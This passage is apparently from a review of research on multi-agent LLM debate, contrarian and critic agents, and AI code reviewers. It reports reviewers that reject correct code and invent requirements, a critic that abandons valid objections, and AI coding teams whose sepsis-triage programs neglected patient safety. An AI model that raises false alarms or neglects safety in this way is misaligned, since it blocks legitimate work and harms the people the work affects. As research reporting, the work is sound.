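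Choi and colleagues then tested changes to the debate whose results weigh against contrarians. In one version, each agent had a 30% chance in every round of adopting the previous majority's answer. This raised Qwen's accuracy after two rounds from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below the accuracy of an immediate vote. Following the majority helped because the majority was usually more accurate than any one agent. In another version, agents kept any right answer they reached. This raised accuracy after five rounds from 71% to 83%, but this method requires the answer key. These results suggest that discussion can greatly improve accuracy if something steers agents toward the truth, and that steering them away from the majority is usually a poor substitute.

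The advantage of voting may depend on the task. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that voting rules improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while rules requiring agreement did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks. Most of Choi and colleagues' experiments used copies of one small model with the same information, so they do not rule out a benefit from discussion among agents that hold different evidence, as in Mansuri and colleagues' job-candidate task.

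A panel of newer models can sound far more critical without becoming more likely to revise its verdict. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models, including GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, debate 50 opinion questions. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile instructions to test the other's position. In every type of group, members ended with the option they had first chosen in more than 92% of comparisons. Qian did not measure accuracy.

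When agents change their answers, dissent may not be the reason. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined 1,040 questions on which five copies of GPT-4o initially disagreed. When the agents reflected without seeing any peer's answer, only 63% of their answers stayed the same. Some of the changes seen in a panel with a contrarian would therefore have happened without the contrarian.

### Telling agents to resist the majority

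The most direct comparison of accuracy with and without an instruction against conformity comes from Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Free-MAD*. They told every agent that some of its peers might be adversaries, and that it should change its answer only if there was a clear sign that the answer was wrong. They also replaced the final vote with a score based on the whole debate, in which an answer gained points when an agent adopted it and lost them when an agent abandoned it. Average accuracy over eight sets of questions, after one round of debate, was:

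| Instruction | Majority vote | Score based on the whole debate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Resist the majority | 55.7% | 64.4% |

Telling agents to resist the majority added 1.7 points with a majority vote and 3.0 with the score, while the score alone added 7 to 9. But with the score, agents given this instruction did worse than ordinary debaters on logical and knowledge questions. Cui and colleagues attribute this to models that lacked the relevant knowledge and changed their answers more or less at random.

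These agents resisted the majority but did not automatically oppose it, so the result does not test Galam's rule. An agent that followed the rule could also distort the scoring, because any answer it switched to would gain points.

*RedDebate* (2025), which uses debate to make models' responses safer, comes closer to using a planted opponent. Under one of its prompts, a "devil" agent must reject the responses of certain named agents "regardless of their accuracy or validity". Because the devil agent opposes those agents rather than the majority, it could end up defending the majority's answer if they were a minority.

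A milder approach is to make every agent give more weight to its own judgment. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents judge 448 fact-checked claims and used a formula to control how strongly each agent's peers influenced it. When all seven GPT-4o agents could see one another's answers, the group was right 74% of the time if agents relied entirely on their peers, 85% if they gave their own view a weight of 0.75, and 80% if they gave it full weight. A weight of 0.75 was also most often the best in other groups. The reported standard errors were as high as 9 points, so the exact optimum is uncertain. Even agents that gave their own view full weight only ignored the majority and did not set out to oppose it.

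In the scripted-peer experiments, prompts that helped models keep right answers also made them reject more corrections. Training may avoid this trade-off. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) trained agents to choose which peers to consult and how to revise their answers. In tests with Qwen3-8B, it measured how often agents with the right answer yielded to a wrong majority, and how often agents with the wrong answer accepted a correction from a right majority.

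On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that was not used in training, harmful yielding fell from 41.7% in ordinary debate to 18.3%, acceptance of corrections rose from 79.3% to 86.7%, and accuracy rose from 68.8% to 80.8%. On mathematics problems from MATH-500, also not used in training, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 85.0%, while harmful yielding again fell and acceptance of corrections again rose. On grade-school arithmetic, where ordinary debate was already right 93.5% of the time, accuracy rose by only half a percentage point.

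Even selective agents need at least one member of the group to have the right answer, and neither measure of yielding covers items that every agent initially gets wrong.

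## Tests of AI reviewers told to refute

A refuting reviewer might catch an error that every other agent has made, because it looks for faults in the work itself. Unlike a contrarian, it has to show what is wrong, and in a well-designed system it can concede if it finds nothing. Its value to a panel still depends on how many wrong verdicts it corrects for each right one it overturns.

### A critic for the reviewer

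Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, tested a small system of this kind on code. It works as follows:

1. A main agent writes the code.
2. A reviewer lists any bugs it sees and either approves the code or asks for changes.
3. A critic reads the code and the review, and considers whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any. It then agrees or disagrees with the review.
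4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer responds, and the exchange continues for up to five rounds. Nobody edits the code during this time.
5. The main agent revises the code and a new review begins. The process ends when the reviewer finds no flaws and the critic agrees immediately.

The critic's target depends partly on the reviewer's verdict, as a contrarian's does. The critic can defend code against a false alarm or attack code that the reviewer approved, but unlike a contrarian, it can also agree with the reviewer.

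Qiu and Gill used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every agent. Their first experiment used 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that checks each program against hidden tests. They compared the system with simpler kinds of review and with MARS, in which three reviewers work independently and a fourth agent combines their reports.

| Method | Agents | Problems solved | Hard problems solved (of 57) |
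|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Author critiques its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Reviewer and critic | 3 | 87% | 43 |

The lead over MARS is about five problems, which could be due to chance. It is also uncertain because the paper's text gives figures for MARS (85% and 43 hard problems) that contradict its table.

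A larger test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported by users of open-source software. The agent solved 75.2% with the reviewer and critic, 72.6% with MARS and 71.6% with no review. With the reviewer and critic, it solved a net 18 more problems than with no review, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

That net figure includes losses as well as gains. In one case, clearing a chart in a plotting library also erased the user's settings for hidden labels. Both without review and with MARS, the agent tried to restore the settings after they were erased, and its patch failed the hidden tests. The critic saw that the reviewer had made the same mistake, and the agent then corrected the function that erased the settings. In another case, an agent without review solved the problem in 24 lines. With review, the reviewer asked about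 a situation that the user's report had not mentioned, and the critic did not reject the question. The main agent then made unnecessary changes that broke the solution.

### Opposition, evidence or extra computation

The LiveCodeBench result does not show that opposition caused the improvement. With one or two ordinary reviewers, the main agent revised its code only once, and MARS allowed at most two rounds. With the critic, revision could continue until both reviewing agents were satisfied, so some of the gain may come from repeated revision. Extra computation alone is not enough, since self-critique and a second reviewer both used more computation without solving more problems. But isolating the critic's contribution would require giving every method the same number of revisions and a similar token budget.

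Qiu and Gill's third test avoids the problem of repeated revision because the agents only wrote reviews. They reviewed 100 real pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, and GPT-5.2 compared their comments with those of human reviewers. The F1 score combines the share of an agent's comments that match a human comment with the share of human comments that the agent also made. One reviewer scored 0.495, two reviewers scored 0.503 and MARS scored 0.501, but the reviewer and critic together scored 0.457.

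The critic failed in two ways. On one pull request, it endorsed the reviewer's doubtful concerns and added another, and GPT-5.2 classified three of the five resulting comments as invented. On another, it found a real bug in code the reviewer had approved, but backed down when the reviewer replied confidently without citing any code.

Qiu and Gill then changed the prompts so that the critic had to agree, cite code that contradicted the review, or label its objection as an unproven concern. If the critic raised a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the bug. The score rose to 0.533 with the same two agents. This is the study's best evidence that opposition helps only when agents have to support their objections.

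The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because Qiu and Gill designed the new prompts after studying failures on this benchmark and then tested them on the same 100 pull requests. The scoring may also count a valid objection as a false alarm if no human reviewer raised it. The required evidence was a quotation from the code, not a failing test.

Opposition without such a rule did poorly in a direct test. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using one 7-billion-parameter model. In adversarial debate, one agent proposed an answer, a second argued for a different one, and a third chose between them after reading the exchange. In reflection, an agent criticized the first answer and then revised it, but was not required to disagree. The table gives accuracy without the model's separate reasoning mode.

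| Method | Hard arithmetic | Science questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 61.7% | 86.9% | 84.2% |
| Reflection | 67.8% | 91.8% | 89.0% |
| Adversarial debate | 48.4% | 82.5% | 78.7% |

On the 1,319 arithmetic questions, adversarial debate lost a net 176 right answers. It also used more tokens than any other method on the science questions, so a lack of computation doesn't explain its failure. Like a contrarian, the second agent had to oppose whatever answer came first, even though that answer was usually right.

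Reflection had an advantage on programming, but it lowered accuracy by 4.3 points when the model was already using its reasoning mode. The judge was the same small model as the debaters, and a stronger one might have rejected more of the bad counterarguments.

### Advocates and skeptics as judges of text

*DEBATE* (Kim, Kim and Yoon, 2024) scores text by having one agent play devil's advocate against other agents' judgments. It outperformed earlier automatic scoring methods on two sets of human-rated text, one of summaries and one of conversations. *CourtEval* (2025) adds a defender to the critic. A grader scores the text, the critic challenges the score, the defender defends it, and the grader scores the text again. *CourtEval* also improved on earlier results on the same two sets.

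In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) assign agents opposite views on whether a summary is accurate, regardless of what the agents would otherwise conclude. They do this because language models often overlook errors in fluent summaries. Making some agents argue that a summary contains an error may expose more errors, but those agents must also argue against accurate summaries.

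*MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of debate from that of better evidence. The system scores school essays on traits such as ideas and organization. An advocate describes only an essay's strengths, a skeptic then describes only its weaknesses, and a judge gives the score. The judge also sees similar essays from across the scale that people have scored.

The researchers tested the system on 2,474 scores where at least one human rater had given the lowest or highest mark, because language models tend to avoid extreme scores. The table shows how often the judge came within one point of that mark.

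| | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| Without scored examples | 42.4% | 57.5% |
| With scored examples | 75.3% | 79.5% |

Examples helped more than debate did, and once the judge had examples, debate added only about four points. On a smaller set of 67 scores, debate without examples lowered agreement from 75.9% to 63.8%. The examples showed the judge how people use the scale, which the two debaters could not do by arguing.

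Keramati and colleagues examined 173 of the system's scores that differed from the human average by more than a point even though the human raters had largely agreed, and found that 146 were too low. They attributed about a third of the errors mainly to the judge adopting the debate's framing, and 17.5% to it accepting a false claim from the debate. Another 27% came from treating placeholders for removed names and dates as writing errors.

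The skeptic may have contributed to this harshness, because it spoke last and could not acknowledge a strength. But the analysis covers only the full system's errors, so it does not show whether a judge without a skeptic would have been less harsh.

It may also be hard to use a model's confidence to filter out a skeptic's weak arguments. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, compared the probabilities a model gave to its own words with another model's rating of the argument. The best correlations with overall quality, where 1 would be perfect, were 0.32 and 0.38 for the advocate on two sets of essays, but only 0.20 and 0.21 for the skeptic.

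### False alarms in code review

A reviewer can become much stricter without being told to refute anything. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models pairs of programs, one correct and one with a bug. They first asked only whether a program met its written requirements. In the fullest version of the prompt, they also asked the model to explain any rejection and correct the code.

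The next table gives the changes from the short prompt to the full one on the 164 pairs in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. I converted the published percentages into numbers of programs.

| Model | Additional bugs caught | Additional correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 44 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3 | 21 |

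Every model gained more false alarms than catches, even though half of the programs were faulty. The balance would be worse in ordinary work, where most submitted code is presumably sound. With the short prompt, Claude accepted 121 correct programs and 4 faulty ones. The full prompt caught three quarters of those faulty programs but rejected a net 13% of the correct ones. The ratio of h to f was therefore about six, and breaking even would require about 30.

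The effect of asking for explanations varied. When Jin and Chen asked Mistral for an explanation but no correction, it rejected fewer correct HumanEval programs and accepted more faulty ones than it did with the short prompt. These models are older than today's best, but the results show that a designer cannot judge a strict prompt by the number of bugs it catches.

Most of the false alarms concerned the program's behaviour rather than its style. In 48% of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, the reviewers claimed a flaw in the logic, often without an example that could be checked, and in 14% they invented a requirement. Jin and Chen propose a filter that tests both the original program and the reviewer's corrected version before accepting the verdict.

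An agent's assigned role may also make it slow to concede. *When Roles Fail* (2026) reports that, in analyses of political statements, one contradicting fact was enough to make an agent abandon its task of interpreting a statement charitably. Supporting facts had a weaker effect on an agent assigned to criticize the statement. If the same is true in code review, a reviewer told to refute may keep objecting after the evidence has resolved its objection. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of AI evaluators, warns that very adversarial designs can lead to arguments over trivial faults.

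Requiring a failing test should reduce such objections, but the test itself can be wrong. In *AdverMCTS* (2026), an attacking agent writes tests to break another agent's programs. The system has no answer key, so it treats differences in the programs' outputs as a sign of error. The attacker exposed 56.7% of the bugs that an ordinary search had missed, with a false-positive rate of 16.1%. About 79% of its alarms were correct.

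That last figure would be much lower for a panel that made few mistakes. Suppose the attacker checked unanimous verdicts like those in Kohli's test, where about one in eleven was wrong. With the same two error rates, only about 26% of its alarms would be right, so an alarm should trigger another check, not overturn the verdict. The attacker could also miss a shared error, because programs that all omit the same rule may produce the same wrong output.

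Some developers now use adversarial agents in working systems. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review*, a practitioner's account, describes 22 pairs of reviewer and developer agents that have handled more than 500 pull requests. It presents adversarial validation as part of a response to the many false alarms from single AI reviews. An agent that tries to refute each reported bug could remove some false alarms, but it could also dismiss real bugs, as Qiu and Gill's reviewer did when it talked the critic out of a valid objection. The number of pull requests shows that people use the system, but not how often its final verdicts are right.

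### Making one agent responsible for safety

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether review makes a team of AI agents as careful as a single agent. In one task, a manager and eight coders built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Teams generally gave less weight to safety than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's.

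The researchers tried assigning a reviewer to each coder, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also tested each arrangement with the reviewers told to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these reviews reliably closed the gap.

Results were better when the manager named a safety lead, one coder who was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file. Across the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 26 percentage points higher with a lead than with the ordinary team, although the effect was uneven in two models. Combining a lead with a written statement of the safety requirements raised the share by 32 points and was the only method that worked reliably.

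Agents in ordinary teams were less likely than those in teams with a safety lead to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it if they noticed that it missed patients. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it accounted for about three quarters of the lead's benefit. A language model labelled these behaviours after the researchers had told it how each run ended, which may have biased the labels. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer can miss a fault because its assignment covers only one part of the system, and that a safety lead can correct this without opposing anyone.

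The main score counts only the sepsis cases caught, so a program that treated every patient would score 100%. The score therefore shows that the lead moved teams toward safety, but not that the teams made better decisions overall. On a second task, recommending news articles, the lead and written requirements together nearly closed the gap for four of the five models. All five were Claude models, so other companies' models might respond differently.

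### Permanent and triggered contrarians

If constant opposition causes too many false alarms, a designer could introduce a challenger only when agents start to agree too quickly. The only direct comparison I found comes from a vendor. Counsel's *What if your devil's advocate is making things worse?* describes 200 business scenarios, each debated by five agents. Human raters scored the recommendations for robustness from 0 to 10. The average was 6.2 without an added challenger, 6.8 with a permanent contrarian and 7.9 with a challenger that joined only when needed.

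According to the page, the permanent contrarian lowered quality, but the page's own scores show a small improvement. The triggered version did score higher than the permanent one, possibly because the other agents began to ignore the permanent contrarian. Their replies to it shrank from an average of 142 words in the first round to 52 in the third, while their replies to one another hardly changed. People discount a devil's advocate in a similar way, but the vendor has an interest in the result, and the scenarios had no answer key, so there was no way to count how many right decisions were overturned.

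No published research seems to have made the same comparison. Fadel and colleagues' remedy included a triggered challenge, but they did not test it separately.

Counsel's trigger fires when disagreement drops sharply between rounds and reviewers change position without citing new evidence. It could therefore detect reviewers giving way to one another, but not an error they all made at the start, because they would not have disagreed about it. A trigger based on unanimity would call in a challenger in that case, but on a panel like Kohli's it would challenge ten right verdicts for every wrong one.
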